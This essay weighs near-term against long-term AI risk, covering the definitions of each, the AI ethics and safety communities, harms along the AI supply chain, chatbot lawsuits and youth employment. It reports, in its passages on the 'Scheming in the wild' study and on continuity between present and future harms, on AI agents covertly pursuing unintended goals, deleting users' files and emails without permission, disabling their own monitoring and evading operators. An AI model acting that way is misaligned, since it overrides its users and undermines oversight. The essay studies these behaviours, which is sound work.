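# Near-term versus long-term AI risk: should present harms set the research agenda?

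## What do "near-term" and "long-term" AI risk mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm some of the people who build and use them, and many researchers fear that more capable systems could do damage on a far larger scale. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about which of these harms to study first. "Near-term" risk usually means risk from today's AI, and "long-term" risk means risk from more advanced AI that may follow. Part of the dispute arises only because people use both terms loosely.

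Two recent projects illustrate the choice. The Data Workers' Inquiry studies data work, the human labour of labelling training data, moderating content and checking the outputs of AI systems. It engaged 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, to investigate their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) write that the workers set the research questions, were paid for their time and owned what they made. They made 21 works, including written reports, comics and documentaries, on subjects such as wage theft and the psychological toll of the job. Miceli, who leads the project, recounts that during one inquiry Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator, discovered that a group of former workers of the outsourcing firm Sama,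 mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi without pay after losing their jobs. Ranta helped eleven of them get home.

The other project, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concerns AI systems that act against their users' wishes. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) start from the danger of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. They regard it as potentially catastrophic. Because laboratory tests for scheming bring out behaviour that may never occur in ordinary use, they looked for real incidents in public sources. They found nearly 700, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. The think tank's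 count for 2026 has since passed 1,600, Eastern Eye (2026) reported, but it is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is, because it depends on what people choose to post on X, and most of those who post are software developers.

Not all of these incidents are loss of control in the strict sense. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses that term only when a model exceeds its authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. Someone whose AI agent deletes a folder, for example, can usually still switch the agent off.

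Calling the inquiry into data work near-term and the search for scheming long-term does little to help a funder decide which should get one more researcher. A deleted inbox is as much a present harm as an unpaid wage. The search for scheming is "long-term" because it is motivated by the fear that more capable systems will behave in the same way with far worse results.

### Four dimensions under two labels

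In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers' definitions of the two terms mixed up four dimensions. *Capabilities* is whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is whether the consequences for society are immediate or much further in the future. *Certainty* is whether the problems are fairly well understood or speculative. *Extremity* is whether researchers are interested in impacts of every size or prioritize very large ones.

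Even a single author may define the two terms along different dimensions. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when a problem occurs and the second on how advanced the technology is, so an issue can fit both or neither. AI deception could fit both, since it is a problem now and could be a worse one later, while a slow social effect of today's software that appears only in thirty years fits neither.

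Capabilities and impacts both describe a time horizon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better read as motives for choosing a subject. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could work productively on that problem when nobody has set foot there. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. These motives conflict because the largest possible harms tend to be the ones we know least about, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the split in the field. But researchers don't have to choose between two extremes, because all four dimensions are matters of degree and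 some questions are both fairly high in stakes and fairly well grounded in current trends.

Researchers with different beliefs can also choose the same topic. One might study current systems out of a special duty to people now alive, another because advanced AI seems too remote to predict, and a third because today's problems seem as serious as any future ones. New evidence that AI was advancing quickly should sway the second researcher but might not sway the others.

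Prunkl and Whittlestone plot capabilities along one axis and impacts along the other. The examples below illustrate the four kinds of case at the corners of this plot.

| | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects far into the future** | Biased automated decisions harden into inequality that outlives the software | People permanently lose control of a system more capable than they are |
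| **Immediate effects** | A data worker goes unpaid for finished work | A very capable agent wrecks a company's records, and the company recovers within weeks |

Most of the public argument concerns unpaid workers and permanent loss of control. Lasting inequality gets overlooked because its cause is near-term and its effect is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible, and how data-hungry applications are affecting privacy norms. Most of their research is in this area because, they say, others have neglected it. The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how algorithmic bias, job losses to automation and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists now.

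A historian might call a harm "lasting" if it continued for a century, while someone concerned with the whole future of humanity may mean many thousands of years. It is not obvious how a biased hiring program could matter over that longer span. A researcher who places a harm in the upper left of the table should explain what would keep it going.

The starting point of the capabilities axis also moves as AI improves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, people in mid-2022 commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, and many thought that true competence in language would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. General-purpose models have since acquired much of that competence. A harm that counted as a risk of "advanced" AI when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote can therefore count as a risk of current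 AI now, even if nobody has changed their mind about the harm itself.

Near-term AI risk is harm from existing or imminent systems, felt now or soon. Long-term risk can mean either harm expected from much more capable AI or harm whose effects last very long, and these two senses need to be kept separate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Its effects are long-term by definition, but the catastrophe itself need not be far off.

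### A quarrel about the wrong question

A well-known exchange in 2016 shows the harm this confusion can do. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that AI more capable than humans could destroy humanity and that work to prevent this should begin well in advance. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, responded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41% of those he approached. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years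 off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey and was still worried. Bostrom had written that an approaching breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book", and even suspected that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. One of those surveys asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni's published response defended the use of data in assessing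 AI risk and apologised for quoting a colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but it did not address the point about dates.

In terms of the four dimensions, Etzioni answered a claim about extremity with evidence about when certain capabilities would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two men really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the danger now.

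A distant arrival date for advanced AI can support waiting only when combined with another premise. Some of the speakers whose arguments *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps supply one about tractability. They reason that if the danger is centuries away, acting now is unlikely to change the outcome, and later generations will be better placed to act. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar sort of forecast. It expected human-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to, but called for more research at once because it estimated that the necessary research and coordination would take several decades, as with climate change. On this view, the arrival date matters only relative to how long a remedy takes, so a longer forecast weakens the case for early work without refuting it. A danger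 forty years off is already urgent if the remedy takes forty years, but can wait if it takes five.

### The two communities

The labels correspond to two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics centres on present harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. AI safety centres on accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with advanced systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces their separate origins. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its researchers look for the source of a failure in the institutions around a system as well as in its code. AI safety grew from the work of Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and took technical form in a list of engineering problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work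 they cannot easily check. It also draws substantially on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do most good, and on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) acknowledges that the two names are just convenient labels. Some people count researchers on "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, as a third camp, and many people fit no camp. Still, the division exists in practice. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaboration on conference papers stays within one community or the other.

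The divide between near-term and long-term risk was less visible at first. In January 2015, some months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. The accompanying document covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and job losses, as well as the control of superintelligent machines. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell signed the letter, as did Etzioni, a year before the quarrel over Bostrom's book.

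In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published in *Nature* an early and influential version of what is now called the distraction argument, which claims that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Some on the other side held that the dangers of advanced AI were far greater than any harm current systems could do. By 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum was writing about "presentists" and "futurists" and trying to reconcile them. *Bridging concerns about AI*, published by the Cambridge centre CSER, called the divide a mistake.

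ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the argument to a much larger public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, which called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics and a co-author of the paper on the Data Workers' Inquiry, was among the critics who accused the letter of promoting a science-fiction scenario over the problems AI was already causing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which made critics suspicious. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, replied that bias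 and misinformation were important and urgent too, and that societies could manage several risks at once.

Accounts of the dispute often discuss the two 2023 texts together, but the texts differ on the point in dispute. The pause letter named propaganda and job automation as well as loss of control, while extinction was the only AI harm named in the May statement. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the pause letter as a sign of common ground.

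### What "start with present harms" can mean

The present-first view, that research should start with present harms, comes in very different versions. Supporters of the exclusive version want researchers to study only present harms. They have to show either that the harms of advanced AI are negligible or that nobody can usefully study them yet, which was Ng's point about Mars. Supporters of the ordering version want researchers to study present harms first and the others later. They accept that future harms matter, so they have to explain why work on those harms can wait. Whether it can depends partly on how soon the harms will arrive compared with how long a remedy would take to develop.

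The method version is advice to start from what people have observed and reason outward. It does not rank harms by importance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay defends something close to it, arguing that researchers should ask what hazards would follow if today's systems gained capabilities that plausibly extend their current ones, in roughly the institutions that exist now. Within that "technological horizon", researchers have evidence to reason from, and people can still change the designs. The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead for a similar reason. A technology's effects are hard to foresee before it matures, and once they are clear it is often too late to change them. Someone who follows the method version may well study loss of control, as the people who collect scheming incidents do.

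Real positions do not always fit neatly into one version. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Müller and Spielkamp present the view of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. They want attention on accountability for systems already in use and reject AGI as the sole focus of debate. But they do not hold the exclusive version, because they also take long-term risks seriously and want guardrails for an uncertain future. They define the longtermism they attack as the idea that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions, which is a stronger claim than that the far future is one key priority among others. A person can reject the stronger claim and still support a great deal of work on existential risk.

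### Continuity between present and future harms

Defenders of the present-first view often add that the choice between present and future harms is partly a false one, because the two are continuous. The claim that they are continuous can also mean several things.

Continuity of cause holds when present harms contribute to a later catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could lead to a failure of coordination and leave society unable to deal with existential threats. They present this path as plausible and acknowledge that part of their case still needs empirical research.

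Continuity of mechanism holds when present failures and feared future ones arise in the same technical way. If an agent deletes files today because its training rewarded finishing the task over respecting limits, and a far more capable system would evade its operators for the same reason, then the deletion is a small example of the same kind of failure, whether or not it helps cause the later one.

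Continuity of remedy holds when the same research or rule reduces both near-term and long-term risks. Roytburg and Miller point to the ethics community's work on transparency and the safety community's work on interpretability, which both try to make opaque models easier to understand. Two risks can share a remedy even when their causes and mechanisms differ. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could expose both a discriminatory benefits system and an agent that disables its own monitoring.

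Evidence for one of these continuities is therefore not evidence for the others, and none of them is enough to decide which project should get the next researcher. Suppose a project on data workers would remove 10 units of present harm and, through some continuity, 1 unit of expected future harm, while a project on loss of control would remove 1 unit of present harm and 20 of future harm. The continuity is real, but the loss-of-control project does more good, 21 units against 11. If that project removed only 5 units of future harm, the data-work project would do more good, even though the continuity would be the same. The choice depends on the sizes of the effects and on whether one is willing to add them up. Müller and Spielkamp, who hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights, would object to adding them. But then their case for the data workers rests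 on those workers' rights, and would hold even if present harms had no connection with any future catastrophe.

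## What harms can be seen along the AI supply chain today?

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions. The clinic bought the chatbot from a small software firm, which built it on a large language model rented from a developer such as OpenAI. The developer depends on companies that supply chips, electricity and labelled data, and on the many people whose writing it copied from the web. These firms and people make up the chatbot's supply chain. Harm can occur anywhere along it, often far from the patient using the chatbot.

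Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace supply links between organisations. Their map covers November 2022 to October 2026 and contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They call an organisation "upstream" if it supplies something another needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". Some chains run through intermediaries. The Chinese company ByteDance, for example, has gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

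The clinic is invented because nobody has documented a real chatbot at every link of the supply chain. At each link, different people act, are harmed and know what happened.

| Link | Who acts | Who may suffer | Who can see the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers, and firms that copy or sell data | Writers, artists, people in photographs | The developer; others mainly through leaks and lawsuits |
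| Data work | Outsourcing firms and their clients | People who label, rate and moderate material | The workers and their employers |
| Computing and energy | Chip makers, data-centre operators, utilities | Neighbours of the sites, other electricity customers, anyone exposed to a warmer climate | Operators in detail; the public mostly as totals |
| Training | The developer | People whom the finished model treats unfairly | The developer; outsiders who test the finished model |
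| Integration | The firm that builds the product | Its customers and their users | Often no single firm |
| Use | The organisation offering the chatbot, and its users | Users, and workers whose tasks the system takes over | Users, their families and the company that holds the chat logs; statisticians, for jobs |
| Redress | Companies, regulators, courts | People who cannot find out whom to hold responsible | Courts and lawyers, case by case |

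### Supply chains and value chains

Attard-Frost and Widder (2024), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, object that regulators and researchers use "supply chain" and "value chain" as if they meant the same thing. They define a supply chain as a one-way movement of goods from producer to consumer. Data, for example, passes from the people it describes to brokers, then to model developers, application makers and users. A value chain also includes what moves in other directions, such as money, information and knowledge. It also includes material resources that accounts focused on data tend to omit, such as the energy and water that data centres consume and the minerals in their hardware. The people involved may value the same exchange quite differently, so "value" here does not mean price.

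A supply-chain analysis of the clinic's chatbot ends when the patient gets an answer. A value-chain researcher would also ask whether the software firm uses the patient's questions to develop the next version, where the clinic's fees go, and whether a receptionist has lost working hours. Lawmakers' choice between these views also matters. Attard-Frost and Widder point out that the European and Canadian frameworks they examined set duties for data and software but none for hardware.

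The label matters less than what a researcher includes, though. Cen and colleagues keep the term "supply chain", but their map can include investors, regulators and loops in which a firm's money returns to it through its customers.

Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed 67 sources from scholarship, government and journalism to find out which harms arise along AI value chains. They began with an existing typology of ethical concerns about AI, which has six types of benefit, eight types of harm with 30 sub-types, and five "metaphysical issues" such as machine consciousness. For each concern they listed the people and activities involved, then searched until they had sources to illustrate the whole list. They describe harms ranging from those in mining and factory work to discrimination in courtrooms and harms from the disposal of old hardware. They also found that a gain for one participant can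 create a risk for another.

One of their cases shows why it helps to look at several links together. Clearview AI copied billions of images from sites such as Facebook and YouTube to build facial recognition that thousands of law-enforcement agencies have since used. The same product raises a problem of consent in how the images were collected and a problem of surveillance in how police use it, and a researcher who studied only one of these links would miss the other problem.

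The review shows a wide range of harms, but it cannot show which are most common or most serious, because Attard-Frost and Widder set out to find a source on every concern. They also describe superintelligence as purely speculative and recommend studying observable value chains instead. Their sample cannot test that judgement because they chose it for illustration.

### Data collection and consent

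The developer of the clinic's underlying model needs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open web. Developers typically copy this text without asking the people who wrote it. Some writers object to losing control of their work, and others fear losing paid work to the model. During the strikes of summer 2023, American screenwriters and actors demanded that studios keep their material and likenesses out of training data.

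A strike or a lawsuit shows that people object, but a court must decide whether a company broke the law. In June 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the California federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the author's permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The ruling applies to one company's conduct, and other judges need not follow it.

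The ruling also shows that training on a book can be legal without the author's consent. Authors whose books Anthropic had lawfully bought and scanned had not agreed to the training either. Anyone who thinks that using people's work without consent wrongs them will therefore see a harm here, even where a court finds no infringement.

Most writers cannot tell whether a particular model was trained on their work, though the developer usually can or at least has the records to find out. Much of what the public knows about training data comes from lawsuits that forced companies to disclose it, which favours people who can afford to sue.

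### Data work and the contracts around it

Developers also pay for data work. In the best-known case, OpenAI engaged workers in Kenya through the outsourcing firm Sama to help filter traumatic content out of ChatGPT, so their work was partly a safety measure. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) recount that when critics objected to pay of less than $2 an hour, OpenAI replied in part that a subcontractor had handled the workers' pay and mental health. Widder and Wong compare this response to that of Nike, which in the 1990s at first disowned the conditions in its suppliers' factories and accepted responsibility only under public pressure.

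Attard-Frost and Widder, drawing on press reporting, write that many of the Kenyan workers suffered psychological harm and were paid too little. These claims need different evidence. Whether a wage is too low depends on what it is compared with, such as the pay for other jobs in Nairobi or the price the client paid for the work. Establishing psychological harm requires medical records or testimony, and some way to separate the effects of the job from those of other hardships.

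Testimony like that in the Data Workers' Inquiry is strong evidence that practices such as wage theft exist and of how they work. But a small group of people who chose to investigate their employers is not a representative sample, so their accounts cannot show what share of data workers go unpaid or fall ill.

To estimate that share, a researcher would need a list of data workers to sample from. No complete list exists, partly because developers buy the work through layers of contractors, who often require workers to keep quiet about their clients. A large mapping project by Cen and colleagues does not fill this gap. They found that one data firm, Scale AI, had prepared training data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the smallest unit in their map is an organisation, and they removed individual people from their main analysis. They searched in English, with words such as "partnership"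 and "investment", starting from 36 large model providers, so their map would probably miss a small contractor that signs a confidential agreement and never issues a press release.

The entries on the map seem mostly reliable. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen entries by hand, 45 were right in every respect, one had an incorrect status and four had sources they could no longer check. So a link on the map is decent evidence that a relationship existed, but the lack of a link is much weaker evidence that there was no relationship, particularly at the lowest-paid end of the chain.

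### Electricity and training

Training the model and running the chatbot both take place in data centres. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the agency projected this would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase. AI facilities would then use nearly 390 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, or about four fifths of what all data centres used in 2025.

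The 2025 figure measures electricity that data centres have already used, while the 2030 figure is a projection that could be wrong. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of it.

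The harm from powering and cooling a data centre depends on how utilities generate the electricity, who pays for new lines, and whether the cooling water comes from a place that has little to spare. Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed sources that connect AI infrastructure with substantial carbon emissions, depletion of fresh water, and damage from mining and electronic waste. But a world total gives a resident of one Virginia county little idea of how a nearby data centre will affect the local electricity price. Working out the clinic chatbot's share would also require the developer's own figures for training and for each answer.

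Developers' training choices can also cause harm, although people usually feel it only once someone uses the model. Amazon developed a hiring tool that discriminated against women, and later stopped using it. Outsiders can often detect such bias without seeing the training data, by giving a finished system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, but they may need the data to explain the bias.

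### How responsibility gets lost between firms

The software firm that sells the clinic its chatbot did not train the model, and the model's developer has probably never heard of the clinic. Engineers have favoured this kind of division since the 1970s, splitting large programs into modules with hidden inner workings so that someone can work on one part without understanding the rest. This saves a lot of effort, but it can also lead engineers to treat the consequences of their work as someone else's responsibility.

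Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but mostly thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

The reasons they gave varied with their position in the chain. Those furthest upstream said their tools were too general for them to foresee particular uses. One compared the work to making machines that make pipe, and said that if a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, "I didn't make the gun". Further down, an engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components declined full responsibility for the software framework because other people had built it. The same engineer expected the next engineer along to know about biased translations, and said the client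 who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Near the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, which made it possible to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

None of these engineers was obviously being unreasonable, since an upstream developer cannot foresee every use and a client knows more about its own customers. But when everyone reasons this way, some testing may never happen. In the clinic's case, the developer could assume that the software firm will test the chatbot on medical questions, the software firm could assume that the developer already has, and the clinic could assume that it has bought a finished product.

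Contracts and trade secrets make this worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about the risks its suppliers built in. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. In other cases the risk arises only when two firms' technologies interact. For example, the developer might have trained its model to be reassuring, and the software firm might have instructed the chatbot to reduce phone calls to reception. Each choice might be harmless alone, but together they could lead the chatbot to tell a patient with chest pain that there is no need to call. The proposed remedy would keep the clinic primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

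If one company did everything, there would be no gaps between firms, but some obstacles to accountability would remain. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that prevent accountability into nine categories, only some of which require more than one firm. Responsibility can also become diffuse among the teams and managers of a single company, and people can shift blame onto the AI system or its users.

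The interviews are limited evidence. Widder and Nafus published them before ChatGPT's release, found participants partly through their own contacts, and spoke to only one woman. They documented how some engineers think about responsibility, but did not measure whether products with longer supply chains do more damage. Participants took more responsibility in some circumstances than in others. The technical lead at the virtual-reality company worried about the firm's reputation, mistrusted the Facebook platform on which its product ran, and thought the company should vet its customers. Widder and Nafus build on such connections by suggesting, for example, that firms buying AI components routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it received a fair wage.

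### Chatbots in court

Harm from the finished chatbot can arise in private conversations, and the company's log may be the only full record. Several lawsuits now concern such conversations. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. According to Tech Policy Press, the attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

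These are allegations. A log can show what a chatbot wrote, and sometimes that alone is damning, but it is harder to show that the chatbot's words caused a death. A service with a very large number of users will have some who are already in crisis, and some of them would come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk overall, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use them, and also count the people a chatbot helped. A court considering one death has the narrower task of deciding what happened to that person and whether the company took reasonable care.

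Harmed users then need redress. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes stopping a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and acting before it occurs (prevention). If the clinic's chatbot enters a wrong allergy in a patient's record, the clinic can switch the chatbot off and correct the record. If the patient has died from the error, the only options left are to compensate the family and prevent the same harm to other people.

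The same work applies these categories to a healthcare system in three simplified markets, to show how a participant's market position affects the chance of harm and the response to it. Market position matters in the real cases too. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so a grieving family knows which company to sue. A patient misled by the clinic's chatbot would face three organisations, each of which could blame the other two. The ChatGPT suits are therefore likely to reveal more about what one large company owes its own users than about who is responsible for a chatbot with a long supply chain.

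People harmed by an AI product may not be compensated even if they know whom to sue. Futurism reported that Character.AI, an AI companion service that investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, though the bankruptcy does not show that the company caused those deaths. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people seeking compensation must usually wait behind its secured lenders.

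The bankruptcy also raised the question of who should own users' conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Such logs are among the best evidence of how chatbots affect people, but many users would want nobody else to read them.

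### Is AI costing young people jobs?

Chatbots may also harm people who never use them. Employers may hire fewer beginners if a model can do the routine work that beginners used to do. Economists can count young people in work, but a 23-year-old who gets no reply to an application has no way to know whether AI was the reason. Harm in data work is hard to see for a different reason, because a worker knows that an employer withheld wages but nobody can count all such workers.

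*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines AI's effect on employment using payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do or assist with, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. That shortfall had been 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

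The 19% is the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. According to a footnote to the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, young people's employment after November 2022 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were later about 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

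The Banque de France and the business school HEC found a comparable pattern in hiring. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Statistics Canada did not find this pattern. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that hiring of young Canadians weakened across industries, including in jobs with little exposure to AI.

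| Country | What the researchers measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | People employed, aged 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
| France | Permanent hires, aged 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, aged 15–29, in the six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

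In relative terms, the Canadian hiring rate fell by about 6% in the jobs most open to replacement by AI and by about 18% in those with low exposure, the reverse of the French pattern. The three studies cover different ages, count different things and classify jobs differently, so they do not flatly contradict one another. They agree that AI has not caused a general collapse in employment. Of about 6,000 French firms, nearly 600 reported intensive use of AI. *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (Alliancy, 2026) reported that hiring of young people had developed less favourably at those firms than at others, but that their total employment had not fallen significantly, in statistical terms, relative to other firms.

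Even within one country, findings about AI and jobs depend on the measure. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. However, the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 it has become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Rates of losing or leaving a job stayed roughly equal across the two kinds of occupation. An occupation can keep growing while becoming harder to enter, for example if the people already in it stay longer.

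Alliancy reports that in France, the number of permanent contracts that ended among workers in their twenties fell by 23% in the occupations most exposed to AI, against 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer posts to refill, so part of the drop in hiring may reflect reluctance to quit in a weak market. But firms could also hire less without laying anyone off if they use AI to avoid replacing the workers who do leave.

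Brynjolfsson and colleagues give reasons for and against blaming AI. The American gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment has held steady or grown where AI mostly helps workers. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They conclude that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

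Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the recent Statistics Canada study, points to American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as other influences on young Canadians' prospects. Hiring into coding jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. An economist who measured from that peak would find a much steeper fall, and could easily attribute to AI a correction that would have happened anyway.

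Better records of when firms adopted AI would help separate these explanations. The French researchers measured how intensively firms used AI only at the start of 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened. With adoption dates, economists could check whether each firm cut back on young recruits before or after it began using AI.

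## Why start the research agenda with present harms?

Advocates of studying present harms first argue that researchers can build on good evidence where it exists and should collect it where it is missing. For example, economists can count how many young Americans work in jobs exposed to AI, but nobody can count the data workers who go unpaid. Advocates also argue that victims have moral claims, that people might be able to hold companies responsible, and that machines nobody has built are difficult to study. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they lead to different research agendas.

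### Present harms are better evidenced

The argument from evidence is that researchers should generally work on dangers for which there is good evidence, and the evidence that AI systems discriminate, mislead and help employers to underpay is much better than the evidence that they could end humanity. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender make this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. People who fear extinction, they say, rely on company research that nobody can reproduce. For example, OpenAI reported that its models could solve problems absent from their training data but would not describe the data, so outsiders could not check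 the claim.

The complaint about secrecy is fair, but secrecy is equally a reason to doubt a company's claim that its model is harmless. Hanna and Bender also call the destruction of humanity by machines a fantasy, partly because they think language models cannot reason, a view that has become much harder to defend as models have improved.

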